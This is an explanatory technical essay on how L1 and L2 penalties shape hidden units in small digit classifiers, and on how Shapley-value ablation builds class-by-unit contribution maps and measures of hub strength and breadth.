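# Sparse hub units and polysemantic neurons in regularised neural networks

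## Units, penalties and the several meanings of sparse

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective, and this penalty grows with the size of the weights. Engineers use it mainly to improve performance on new examples, but it also changes how work is divided inside the network. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues found in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) that in a classifier of handwritten digits trained with such a penalty, a few hidden units, called hubs, matter for nearly every digit, while most matter for practically none.

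This needs explaining, because the penalty is only a sum over individual weights, with no term for units or digits, let alone for one unit serving several digits. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) derives a tendency for outputs to share units from a penalty on squared weights, whereas the digit experiments showed the stronger concentration under a penalty on absolute values.

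### The digit task and the network

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, each showing one handwritten numeral from 0 to 9. Census workers and high-school students wrote the numerals. The usual split is 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each numeral is scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred in the larger frame, so the extreme corners are blank in practically every image.

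The task is very easy by current standards. A linear classifier, which has no hidden units, gets about 12 per cent of the test images wrong, and a plain network with 800 hidden units gets 1.6 per cent wrong. Hidden units are needed for only roughly a tenth of the images, so a network with a few hundred of them probably has many to spare. This may explain why most of them turn out to be idle.

Dixit and colleagues used networks with a single hidden layer of 5 to 200 units. In the notation of Shenouda and colleagues, with the bias written out, such a network is

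f(x) = Σₖ vₖ ReLU(wₖ·x + bₖ), with k running from 1 to K,

where K is the number of hidden units and x is the list of 784 pixel values. The vector wₖ holds the incoming weights of unit k, one per pixel. The unit multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant bₖ, the bias. The function ReLU then replaces a negative total by zero and leaves a positive one alone. The result is the unit's activation, and a unit fires on an image when its activation is above zero. The vector vₖ holds the outgoing weights, one for each of the ten classes. So f(x) is a list of ten scores, and the highest score gives the network's answer. (Most networks also add a bias to each score, which makes no difference to what follows.)

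Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 on some image, an outgoing weight of 0.5 to the class "4" and one of −0.3 to the class "9". It then adds 1 to the score for 4 and subtracts 0.6 from the score for 9. The unit passes the same activation to all ten classes, scaled by the weight to each, so it cannot send separate information to 4 and 9. Dixit and colleagues switched units off by setting their activations to zero, which removes a unit's contribution to all ten scores at once.

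With 200 hidden units there are 156,800 incoming weights and only 2,000 outgoing ones. A penalty that treats all weights alike falls on both.

### What L1 and L2 do to a weight

Training minimises the error on the data plus the penalty. The two common penalties are

L1: λ Σ |w|  and  L2: (λ/2) Σ w²,

where the sums run over all the weights and λ sets the strength. Some writers leave out the ½, which only rescales λ. L2 also goes by the name of weight decay.

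Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against the slope of the objective. The L1 penalty contributes a slope of +λ for any positive weight and −λ for any negative one, while the L2 penalty contributes λw. L1 therefore pulls weights of 1 and 0.01 toward zero with equal strength, while L2 pulls the larger weight a hundred times more strongly.

This makes a large difference over many steps. With a learning rate η (the factor that scales each step) of 0.1, λ = 0.001 and the penalty acting alone, L1 subtracts 0.0001 from the weight at every step, while L2 multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ = 0.9999. *Weight Decay*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives this form of the L2 update.

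| Penalty | Start | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| L1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| L2 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0037 |
| L2 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

Suppose one weight is a hundred times as large as another and only the penalty acts on them. L1 reduces the small weight to zero by the time the large one has lost a hundredth of its size, whereas L2 shrinks both but keeps their ratio the same. In the digit task, only the penalty acts on the weights leading from a pixel that is always blank, because that pixel contributes nothing to the error.

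Most weights do affect the error, and they settle where the slopes of the error and the penalty cancel. Fleuret's lecture handout *L2 and L1 penalties* gives a one-variable example. The error is (x − 1)² + (x − 1)³/6, which has its minimum at x = 1 and a slope of −3/2 at zero. An L1 penalty stronger than 3/2 outweighs that slope and puts the minimum exactly at zero. An L2 penalty of any strength cannot do this, because its own slope is zero at x = 0; adding 4x² still leaves the minimum at about 0.17. Under an L1 penalty of strength λ, a weight therefore stays nonzero only if the error's slope at zero is steeper than λ.

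L2 is also selective, though more gently. *Weight Decay* shows that in linear regression, L2 multiplies the unpenalised solution by μ/(μ + λ) along each independent direction of input variation, where μ is the variance in that direction. The solution therefore keeps almost all of its weight in directions where the inputs vary a lot, and loses most of it where they hardly vary.

### Why L1 training leaves tiny weights

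The weights in the table reach exactly zero only because they start at whole multiples of the step. Any other weight steps past zero, the sign of the slope flips, and the next step moves it back. Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, gives the example of a weight that starts at 0.5053 with a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 1. It falls by 0.01 a step until it reaches 0.0053, then alternates between 0.0053 and −0.0047. Kumar proved that with a random start and a fixed learning rate, gradient descent on the L1 penalty alone leaves every weight nonzero with probability 1.

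The width of the oscillation is the learning rate times λ, so a stronger penalty can result in larger weights. Kumar saw this in an image classifier as well. With λ = 2, fewer than 0.2 per cent of the weights ended up smaller than 0.00001, compared with more than 90 per cent when the penalty was at least a thousand times weaker. The step size explains much of this difference. At a learning rate of 0.003, the strong penalty moved each weight by 0.006 at a time, six hundred times the 0.00001 cutoff, while the weak penalty moved it by less than the cutoff.

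The problem comes from the optimisation method, and other methods avoid it. *spred* (2022) reports that plain gradient descent "never reached a sparse solution" in tests on linear regression, where the exact L1 solution is known. The paper proposes a different way of training with L1, which recovers the correct solution. Fleuret uses an older method, the proximal step, which sets a weight to zero when the penalty would otherwise push it past zero. In a small convolutional network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, this set 62 per cent of the weights exactly to zero at λ = 0.0002, and the test error rose from 6.4 to 10.1 per cent. At λ = 0.0005, more than 90 per cent of the weights were zero and the network misclassified half the test images.

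Dixit and colleagues describe the L1 penalty as making some weights "almost zero", which is what the ordinary method would produce. One therefore cannot find the idle units by looking for weights of exactly zero. Tiny weights can also add up to a large effect. For example, a hundred inked pixels of brightness 1, each with a weight of 0.005, together add 0.5 to a unit's input. One has to switch a unit off to determine whether it is idle.

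### Four things called sparse

"Sparse" means that most of something is zero or absent. Neural network researchers use the word for different things, and at least four of these uses matter here.

Weight sparsity means that few weights are nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, which guarantees exact zeros without relying on L1. They wanted a network that people could understand one connection at a time, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining nonzero weights can be interpreted individually.

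Activation sparsity means that few units fire on a given input. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) classes it as ephemeral because the set of silent units changes from one input to the next, whereas a deleted weight stays deleted. It can arise without a penalty, because ReLU outputs zero whenever a unit's summed input is negative. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) distinguishes these zeros from those that designers induce, for example with an activation penalty. This penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with how strongly units fire and does not include their weights.

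Sparse weights and sparse activations do not always go together in practice. Loroch, Pfreundt and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with each penalty and then zeroed as many weights as they could with almost no loss of accuracy. They could zero 26 per cent after L2 and 50 per cent after L1. The share of silent activations did not rise consistently from L2 to L1. It fell from 72 to 51 per cent in the first layer, rose from 53 to 66 in the second and fell from 66 to 59 in the third. The difference is clearer in mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral, a language model that runs two of the eight sub-networks in each layer for any given piece of text. Gao and colleagues point out that almost all the weights in such models are nonzero.

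Sparse activation in one layer does not guarantee sparse activation in the next either. Cho points out in *Three faces of sparsity* that a ReLU layer can turn a short code with few nonzero entries into a dense pattern. An image of the digit 1 has few inked pixels, but every hidden unit may still fire on it.

In the third sense of "sparse", the one that applies to hubs, most units do not matter on any input. A unit can fire on every image and still be useless if its outgoing weights are close to zero or if other units make up for its loss.

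In its fourth sense, "sparse" describes the input data rather than the network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a vertical stroke, and features are sparse when each is rarely present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in this sense.

A toy example shows how all four differ. Each image has four pixels, exactly one of which is lit, and its class is the position of the lit pixel. The network has four hidden units and no biases, so it has 16 incoming and 16 outgoing weights.

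In the split version, each unit has one incoming weight of 1, from its own pixel, and one outgoing weight of 1, to its own class. In the shared version, two units handle all four images and the other two have only zero weights. The four images produce the activations (5, 1), (4, 3), (3, 4) and (1, 5) in the two working units, and the weights from these units to each class equal the activations for that class's image. The second image gives the four classes scores of 23, 25, 24 and 19, so the network correctly chooses the second class. It also classifies the other three images correctly.

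| | Split | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 8 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Units firing on an image | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Units whose removal causes errors | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Images in which a given pixel is lit | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |

Both versions classify every image correctly. The split version has sparser weights and activations, while the shared version has fewer working units. Feature sparsity is the same for both because the data are the same. Removing a unit from the split version makes one class fail. Removing either of the shared version's two working units, which are hubs, makes the network give the same answer for every image, so three of the four classes fail.

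These two units also illustrate two terms that are easily confused with "hub". A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features, and each of these units responds to all four pixels. A layer shows superposition when it uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Without the two dead units, this layer represents four features in two dimensions. But the three properties coincide here only because of how the example is built. A unit that detected only a vertical stroke, and fed the scores for 1, 4, 7 and 9, could be a hub while responding to a single feature.

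## How a contribution map by class and unit is computed

A contribution map is a table with one row per class and one column per hidden unit. Each entry measures how much that unit contributes to the network's performance on that class. Switching off each unit in turn and measuring how much the accuracy on each class drops gives the wrong entries when two units do the same job. Accuracy stays the same when either one is switched off, because the other still does the job, so both appear to contribute nothing.

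### Why single ablation misses shared work

Biologists have the same problem with genes. Experiments that disable one element at a time often show little effect, possibly because of duplicate genes or alternative pathways (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005, *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*).

Language models also contain backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a drink, the model correctly continues with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between words, help to produce the name. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" was originally 2.57, and switching off all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight other heads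 compensated. Switching off all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

More careful measurement of the intact network does not always distinguish a backup component from a useless one. Gong and colleagues prove that the two can have the same activation, the same local influence on the output and the same single-ablation effect of zero, and differ only once the primary components are removed. They therefore rank heads by how much their ablation effect grows after the three primary heads are removed. This ranking placed a known backup above another head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for the best ranking based on the intact model.

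This works when the primary components are known in advance. In a digit classifier with 200 hidden units, nobody knows which units to remove first. The Shapley value avoids this problem by averaging each unit's contribution over every possible order of removal.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Here the participants are hidden units and the proceeds are the network's performance. Let V(S) be the performance when only the units in the set S are intact and all others are off. The marginal contribution of unit i to S is the improvement from switching it on:

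V(S with i) − V(S).

This number depends on which units are already on. So one puts all n units in some order, starts with everything off and switches the units on one by one. Each unit gets credit for the change in V when its turn comes. Its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all n! orderings:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [V(Sᵢ with i) − V(Sᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the orderings and Sᵢ is the set of units that come before i in each.

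The Shapley value is the only formula that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the contributions of all units to add up to the difference between the intact network's performance and its performance with every unit off. Symmetry requires two units that always change performance by the same amount to get the same value. The null-player axiom requires a unit that never changes performance to get zero. Additivity requires that when one performance measure is the sum of two others, a unit's contribution to the sum equals the sum of its contributions to the parts.

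Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the ten digits, weighted by each digit's share of the images. By additivity, a unit's contribution to overall accuracy is the same weighted average of the ten entries in its column.

### An example with three units

Suppose a network has two classes and three hidden units, A, B and C, where A and B are duplicates. The network gets class 1 right if A or B is on. It gets class 2 right if C is on and at least one of A and B is on. Accuracy on each class is either 0 or 1, so in each ordering of the units, the one unit that turns the answer from wrong to right gets all the credit for that class.

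| Order of switching on | Credit for class 1 | Credit for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | C |
| A, C, B | A | C |
| B, A, C | B | C |
| B, C, A | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | A |
| C, B, A | B | B |

For class 1, A and B each get the credit in three of the six orderings, and C never does. For class 2, C gets the credit in four orderings, and A and B get it in one each. Dividing these counts by six gives the contribution map, shown here with the results of single ablation.

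| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Class 1, single ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 2, Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Class 2, single ablation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Single ablation gives A and B a score of zero for both classes, although the network fails completely when both are removed. C gets the same score for class 1, but it contributes nothing to that class. The Shapley values show that A and B contribute to both classes and C only to class 2. C has the largest share of class 2 because no other unit can substitute for it.

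The values also depend on how many copies of a unit the network has. If a single unit D replaces A and B, it contributes 1 to class 1 and 1/2 to class 2. A and B each contributed 1/2 to class 1 and 1/6 to class 2, so their combined contribution to class 2 was 1/3, less than D's. A network that does a job with one unit therefore has larger entries in its map than an equally accurate network that uses two copies. This matters when comparing networks trained with and without a penalty, since one may contain fewer duplicates.

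### Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis, step by step

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), a paper on language models, can calculate exact Shapley values because it divides the credit for an attention head among just three inputs, which gives only eight sets to test. With 200 units there are 2²⁰⁰ sets, or about 10⁶⁰, so Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis (MSA) estimates the average from a random sample of orderings. The procedure for a digit classifier is as follows.

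1. Draw a random ordering of the hidden units.
2. Start with the intact network and switch the units off one at a time in that order, without switching any back on.
3. After each ablation, run the test images through the network and record the accuracy on each of the ten digits.
4. Subtract these ten accuracies from the ten before the ablation. The differences are the marginal contributions of the unit that has just gone.
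5. Repeat with new orderings, then average each unit's differences. The ten averages form its column in the map.

Switching units off in a random order gives the same averages as switching them on, because every ordering is equally likely in either direction.

With 200 units and 1,000 orderings, this takes about 200,000 rounds of testing. All ten rows come from the same rounds, so a map by class takes no more compute than a single column of overall scores. Each round also takes little compute when the network has only one hidden layer, because ablating a unit leaves the other units' activations unchanged and only removes that unit's share of each class score.

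With every hidden unit off, the class scores no longer depend on the image, so the network predicts the same digit every time. It classifies every image of that digit correctly and all other images incorrectly. By the efficiency axiom, the units' contributions to that digit add up to roughly zero, while their contributions to each of the other nine add up to nearly 1. Small or negative entries in that digit's row of the map may therefore reflect the network's default prediction rather than show that the units contribute little to recognising the digit.

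### From brain lesions to classifiers

*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced MSA, which uses experiments that damage several parts of a system at once to work out which parts perform a function. According to Kaufman and colleagues, MSA was first applied to a model of the neurons that control swimming in lampreys and to experiments that deactivated parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

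Kaufman and colleagues then applied the method to a roundworm's ability to find chemicals. Other researchers had destroyed 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons and tested the worms with several attractants. Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model on these results to predict the rest. They then computed a "contribution matrix" with a row for each attractant and a column for each pair of neurons, the same layout as a map of digits and units. One pair of neurons was the most important for every attractant, much like a hub. Another pair had a negative contribution, meaning that worms did better on average without it.

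Researchers can carry out the ablations in an artificial network instead of predicting them. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) did this in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, using a network that played Space Invaders. It had 19 neurons and 51 connections, and scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. The study used 1,000 orderings of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections. Neuron 0 seemed hardly to matter when it was ablated alone, but MSA ranked it first.

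The cause was a conflict between two connections to neuron 0, which stood for "no action". One of its inputs excited it, and a connection from the neuron back to itself inhibited it. Removing only the self-connection let neuron 0 dominate, and the player froze. The network played normally again once both connections were removed. Ablating the whole neuron removed both at once and did no harm.

Single ablation correctly showed that the intact network could do without neuron 0, although Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that the method gives biased results. MSA instead measured how much the neuron mattered on average across networks with other parts missing. A high contribution therefore does not guarantee that removing the unit from an intact network will hurt its performance.

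In that study, V was a single number, the game score. Dixit and colleagues extended MSA to outputs with many dimensions, such as all the pixels of a generated image. V(S) becomes a list, and the subtraction and averaging happen separately for each entry. Each unit gets a list of contributions, which they call a Shapley Mode. For the digit networks, V(S) lists the ten class accuracies, and the modes of all the units side by side form the contribution map.

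### Neuron Shapley and the few critical filters

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the same formula to a much larger network, Inception-v3, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and has 17,216 filters before its final layer. A filter responds to the same pattern anywhere in an image, and counts as one unit here. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 8 per cent, while removing 20 random filters made no difference.

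These figures imply that some of the filters contribute to many classes. Accuracy on any one class can fall by at most 100 points, so a drop of 66 points averaged over 1,000 equally common classes must affect at least 660 of them. With 20 filters, that is an average of at least 33 classes per filter.

Ghorbani and Zou used two shortcuts to reduce the computation. The first was to stop early in each ordering. Removing about a tenth of the filters at random is enough to ruin Inception-v3's performance, so once accuracy falls below a threshold, the algorithm gives the remaining filters zero credit. The second was a bandit algorithm, which decides how to allocate a limited number of trials. It keeps a range of plausible values for each filter and samples only the filters whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. In SqueezeNet, a smaller network, this cut the number of samples to 8.7 per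 cent of what plain sampling needed. The Inception-v3 calculation still took about 45 million passes through the network, or 21 hours on 100 machines.

The bandit algorithm is good at finding the most important filters but uses little computation on the rest, while a contribution map needs an estimate for every unit and every class. The algorithm's estimates may still be accurate enough, since in SqueezeNet they correlated closely with those from plain sampling (R² = 0.975).

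Ghorbani and Zou also computed Shapley values for individual classes, with V defined as the share of a class's images that the network recognises. Removing the 40 most important filters for zebras, for example, badly damaged recognition of zebras but left overall accuracy intact. However, they had first excluded the 20 per cent of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, which would have included any hubs. The experiment therefore shows that specialised filters exist, but not how much they contribute compared with hubs.

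### Choices that change the map

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the value function V "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley methods. The paper discusses input features, but the choice of V matters just as much for hidden units.

Dixit and colleagues used accuracy on each class. Using the class score instead would make sampling unnecessary in a network with one hidden layer, because each unit adds to the score independently of the others. If ablated units are set to zero, a unit's marginal contribution is therefore the same in every ordering, and one ablation per unit gives the exact Shapley value.

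One unit in such a network can make up for the loss of another only because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the correct class's lead. Suppose "4" is the correct answer for an image and leads by 3 points, with two duplicate units each adding 2 points to that lead. Turning off one unit leaves "4" ahead by 1, so the answer is still right, but turning off both puts it behind by 1 and makes the answer wrong. Ablating one unit at a time and measuring accuracy therefore gives each unit a contribution of zero, while measuring the score gives each its 2 points.

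A map based on scores can make a unit look like a perfect hub even if it never changes the network's answer. For example, a unit that adds 5 points to every class on every image would have an entry of 5 in all ten rows, while a map based on accuracy would correctly give it zero. Measuring a class's lead over its strongest rival also solves this problem, but removing units can change which class is the strongest rival, so the order of ablation matters again.

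The map also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. Dixit and colleagues set the activation to zero, while Ghorbani and Zou used the filter's mean output to preserve the average signal from each layer. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean replacement deletes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. A unit with an activation of 2 on every image carries no information about the digit and only adds a fixed bias to each class score. Setting it to zero removes this bias and may change many answers, whereas setting it to its mean changes nothing. Such a unit can therefore look like a hub in a map made with zeros, even though it would look idle in one made with means.

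Zero is not inherently a neutral value, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with means. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacing activations with zero did significantly less damage than replacing them with the mean in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The activation function may explain this, since ReLU units often output zero in normal use. A unit that usually outputs zero and occasionally has a large activation may almost never output its mean.

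Even the same replacement can affect two units differently. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured ablations of neurons in language models on a scale where 1 is the neuron's normal signal about the answer, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. The positions of zero and mean replacement on this scale varied from prompt to prompt. An ablation may remove only part of a neuron's information, or overshoot and supply some false information.

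The map also depends on the test images. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports an ablation that lowered accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6 per cent on average but had large effects on a different kind of data. A unit that looks idle on ordinary digits could matter for unusual handwriting.

Too few orderings make the map noisy. In the three-unit example, A gets credit for class 2 in one of the six orderings, so its marginal contribution has a mean of 1/6 and a standard deviation of 0.37. The standard error of the estimated mean is 0.037 with 100 random orderings and 0.012 with 1,000. Fakhar and Hilgetag chose 1,000 orderings after finding that larger samples gave consistent values. Dixit and colleagues also used 1,000 for the language model Mixtral, but do not state the number for the digit networks. Checking the row sums does not detect this noise, because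 the marginal contributions in each ordering already add up to the correct total.

### The objection that ablated networks are unlike the trained one

A unit is equally likely to appear at any point in an ordering. In a network of 200 units, about half of a unit's marginal contributions are therefore measured with at least 100 other units already off. The network was not trained to work with so many units off, so its behaviour in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

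Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common ways of altering a network's activations produce patterns that differ from the natural ones. Some differences were harmless because they did not affect the later layers. In constructed examples, others activated pathways that natural inputs never activate, which can make a wrong explanation look right.

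This danger is smaller in the digit networks than in deep ones, because a network with a single hidden layer has no later hidden units for the ablation to disturb. The ablation can still produce combinations of scores that never occur in the intact network.

A better replacement value can reduce the problem in deeper networks. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, where the information a component carried is lost, from spoofing, where the replacement inserts misleading information. They choose the constant that keeps the ablated model's output as close as possible to the original, and prove that this causes the least damage of any replacement that does not depend on the input. On the GPT-2 name task, it caused 11 per cent as much damage as zero replacement for the median component, and 33 per cent as much as mean replacement. Most of the damage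 from the usual methods was thus due to spoofing. Combining this approach with MSA would take a lot of computation if one had to find new constants for every set of ablated units.

Another option is to train the network with dropout, which switches off random units during training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zeros are typically outside the range of normal activity for networks trained without dropout or a similar method. Ghorbani and Zou trained a version of SqueezeNet in which each filter had a 50 per cent chance of being off. The network kept working when almost half its filters were removed, starting with the least valuable, but removing the 30 most valuable still destroyed its performance. A few filters can therefore be critical even in a network trained with filters missing. But dropout also moved the contributions closer to zero and lowered accuracy from 98 to 95 per cent,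 so the resulting map describes a different network from the one trained without dropout.

Ghorbani and Zou point out that retraining after each ablation would take far too much computation. It would also measure how well the network can learn to work without a unit, rather than what the unit does now.

Measuring the contribution of redundant units requires some damage to the network, because removing one has no effect on accuracy until its backup is gone too. In the three-unit example, all of A's credit for class 1 comes from orderings in which B is still off. One can still test the map's predictions on a nearly intact network. Ghorbani and Zou did this when they removed the top 10 and 20 filters, which left more than 99.8 per cent of the filters in place.

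### Interactions and mechanisms

Two networks can have identical maps even though ablation affects them differently. Suppose one network has two duplicate units, either of which is enough for the right answer, and another network needs both of its units. Every unit has a Shapley value of 1/2. In the second network, this is because the credit goes to whichever unit is added second. Removing one unit has no effect on the first network but breaks the second.

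Keinan and colleagues' method includes a measure of interaction that separates these cases. It treats units i and j as one combined unit and computes

I = φ(i and j together) − φ(i when j is off) − φ(j when i is off).

For the duplicates, I = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and for the pair that must work together, I = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A negative value means redundancy and a positive one means cooperation. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the interaction for class 2 is −1/2 between A and B and +1/2 between A and C.

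These calculations take a lot of computation, because 200 units form 19,900 pairs and each pair needs several Shapley values. Fakhar and Hilgetag cut the number of orderings from 1,000 to 100 when they measured interactions between connections. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) uses a simpler measure for language models. It compares the effect of ablating two neurons at the same time to the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. Neither measure covers interactions that only appear among three or more units.

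Averaging can also hide a unit's effect entirely. Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons that oppose a model's main signal and whose effect changes sign when that signal is reversed. In normal use, one neuron in a Llama model had an effect of −0.10 on the model's preference for the correct verdict. The effect rose to +0.25 as they weakened and then reversed the main signal. Averaged over many conditions, the effect of such a neuron could be close to zero. The same could happen with a unit that helps the network recognise half of the 4s and makes it misread the other half.

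Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that contributions do not show how a unit works. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to follow neuron 0's activity and connections during the game to find out why it mattered. In a digit classifier, ten large entries in a unit's column likewise do not show whether the unit is polysemantic.

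## What makes a unit a hub, and how concentration is measured

Dixit and colleagues identify hubs by eye, as vertical strips in their contribution maps. Each strip is a column with large entries for most digits. They give no numerical cut-off for how large the entries must be or how many digits a strip must cover, so two readers could count different numbers of hubs in the same map.

The Shapley value does not supply a cut-off either. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that any attribution rule satisfying the four Shapley axioms must score each output separately. The theorem is about input features, but hidden units play the same role in the formula. A definition of a hub therefore has to combine the rows after the map is complete. The definition below is a proposal rather than an established standard.

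### Strength and breadth

A unit's strength is the sum of the entries in its column. If the test set has the same number of images of each digit, this is ten times the unit's contribution to overall accuracy. In an accurate digit classifier, every row except the default digit's adds up to nearly 1, so the strengths of all the units add up to about 9. This total is nearly the same however many units the network has, so we can express each unit's strength as a share of it.

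A unit's strength alone does not show what it does for individual classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. They therefore also recorded the largest drop in accuracy on any class when each unit was removed. Specialists score highly on this measure, but it does not distinguish them from hubs, since a unit that matters equally to every class could have the same largest drop.

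Breadth supplies the missing information. Take the positive entries in a unit's column and divide each by their sum, which gives shares qⱼ that add up to 1. Then

breadth = exp(−Σ qⱼ ln qⱼ).

The negated sum is the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread. Its exponential is an effective number of classes. A unit that contributes equally to four classes and nothing to the rest has a breadth of 4, and a unit that contributes to only a single class has a breadth of 1. Negative entries reduce a unit's strength but do not count toward its breadth.

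The following map has five units and four classes, leaving out the default class.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 2 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Class 3 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Class 4 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Strength | 1.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Share of total | 48% | 12.5% | 2% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Breadth | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

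Suppose a hub must have at least a tenth of the total strength and a breadth of more than half the number of classes. Only A qualifies. B has the largest entry for class 1 but contributes to no other class, and C contributes to every class, but only slightly. D has a breadth of exactly half the number of classes, so it would qualify if the rule required at least half. Any cut-off is a convention, so it is better to publish the strength and breadth of every unit than just a count of hubs.

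In a ten-digit classifier, a perfect specialist has a strength of 1 out of about 9, or 11 per cent, so it would meet the strength criterion for a hub and fail only the breadth criterion.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units of all these kinds in a small digit classifier with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. They removed units one at a time, so the results are not Shapley values. Removing unit 12 of the first layer lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by about 30 on 6 and 8, and by less than 10 on the rest. These figures imply a breadth of 5 to 7 digits. Removing unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points and mainly affected the digit 1, while removing unit 6 lowered it by only 1.4 points. Unit 3 shows why the sign of an entry matters, since removing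 it lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

### Hubs in the graph sense

In network science, a hub is a node with an important position in the pattern of connections. *Uncovering the Transcriptional Correlates of Hub Connectivity in Neural Networks*, a paper on brains, gives the number of connections as the simplest measure. It cites evidence that inactivating more central brain regions has a larger effect on the rest of the network.

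Counting connections doesn't identify hubs in a fully connected digit classifier, because every hidden unit has the same number. Leaving out connections with a weight of zero hardly helps, since ordinary L1 training leaves tiny nonzero weights. Even a unit with large weights can be dispensable if another unit does the same job.

Graph theorists have nevertheless faced the same problem of separating strength from breadth. *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks* divides a network into modules and scores each node in two ways. The first score, z, compares the node's number of links inside its own module with that of the other nodes there, in standard deviations. A node with z of at least 2.5 is a hub. The second is the participation coefficient,

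P = 1 − Σ (share of the node's links that go to module s)²,

which is zero when all the links stay in one module and approaches 1 when they spread evenly over many. *Classes of complex networks defined by role-to-role connectivity profiles* uses P to divide hubs into provincial ones (up to 0.30), connector hubs (up to 0.75) and global hubs (above 0.75). A node whose links spread evenly over m modules has P = 1 − 1/m, so a global hub reaches the equivalent of more than four modules.

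P would also work as a measure of breadth in a contribution map, with classes in place of modules. The cut-off on z works less well, because z depends on the size of the network. Suppose five units contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing. Each of the five then has a z-score of √((N − 5)/5), where N is the number of units. This is 1 in a network of 10 units and 6.2 in a network of 200, so a cut-off of 2.5 would find no hubs in the small network and five in the large one. A cut-off on the share of total strength avoids this.

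### The index of distributed computation

Strength and breadth describe single units. To describe how concentrated the work of a whole network is, Dixit and colleagues use an index of distributed computation. It starts from one contribution cᵢ per unit, squares it and divides by the total:

pᵢ = cᵢ² / Σ cₖ².

The index is the entropy of these shares divided by its largest possible value:

index = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln N.

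The index equals 1 when all units contribute equally and is near 0 when one dominates. Squaring the contributions gives larger ones more weight. For example, two units that contribute 0.8 and 0.4 have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and an index of 0.72. Without squaring, the shares would be 2/3 and 1/3, and the index would be 0.92. Squaring also removes the sign, so a harmful unit counts as much as an equally helpful one.

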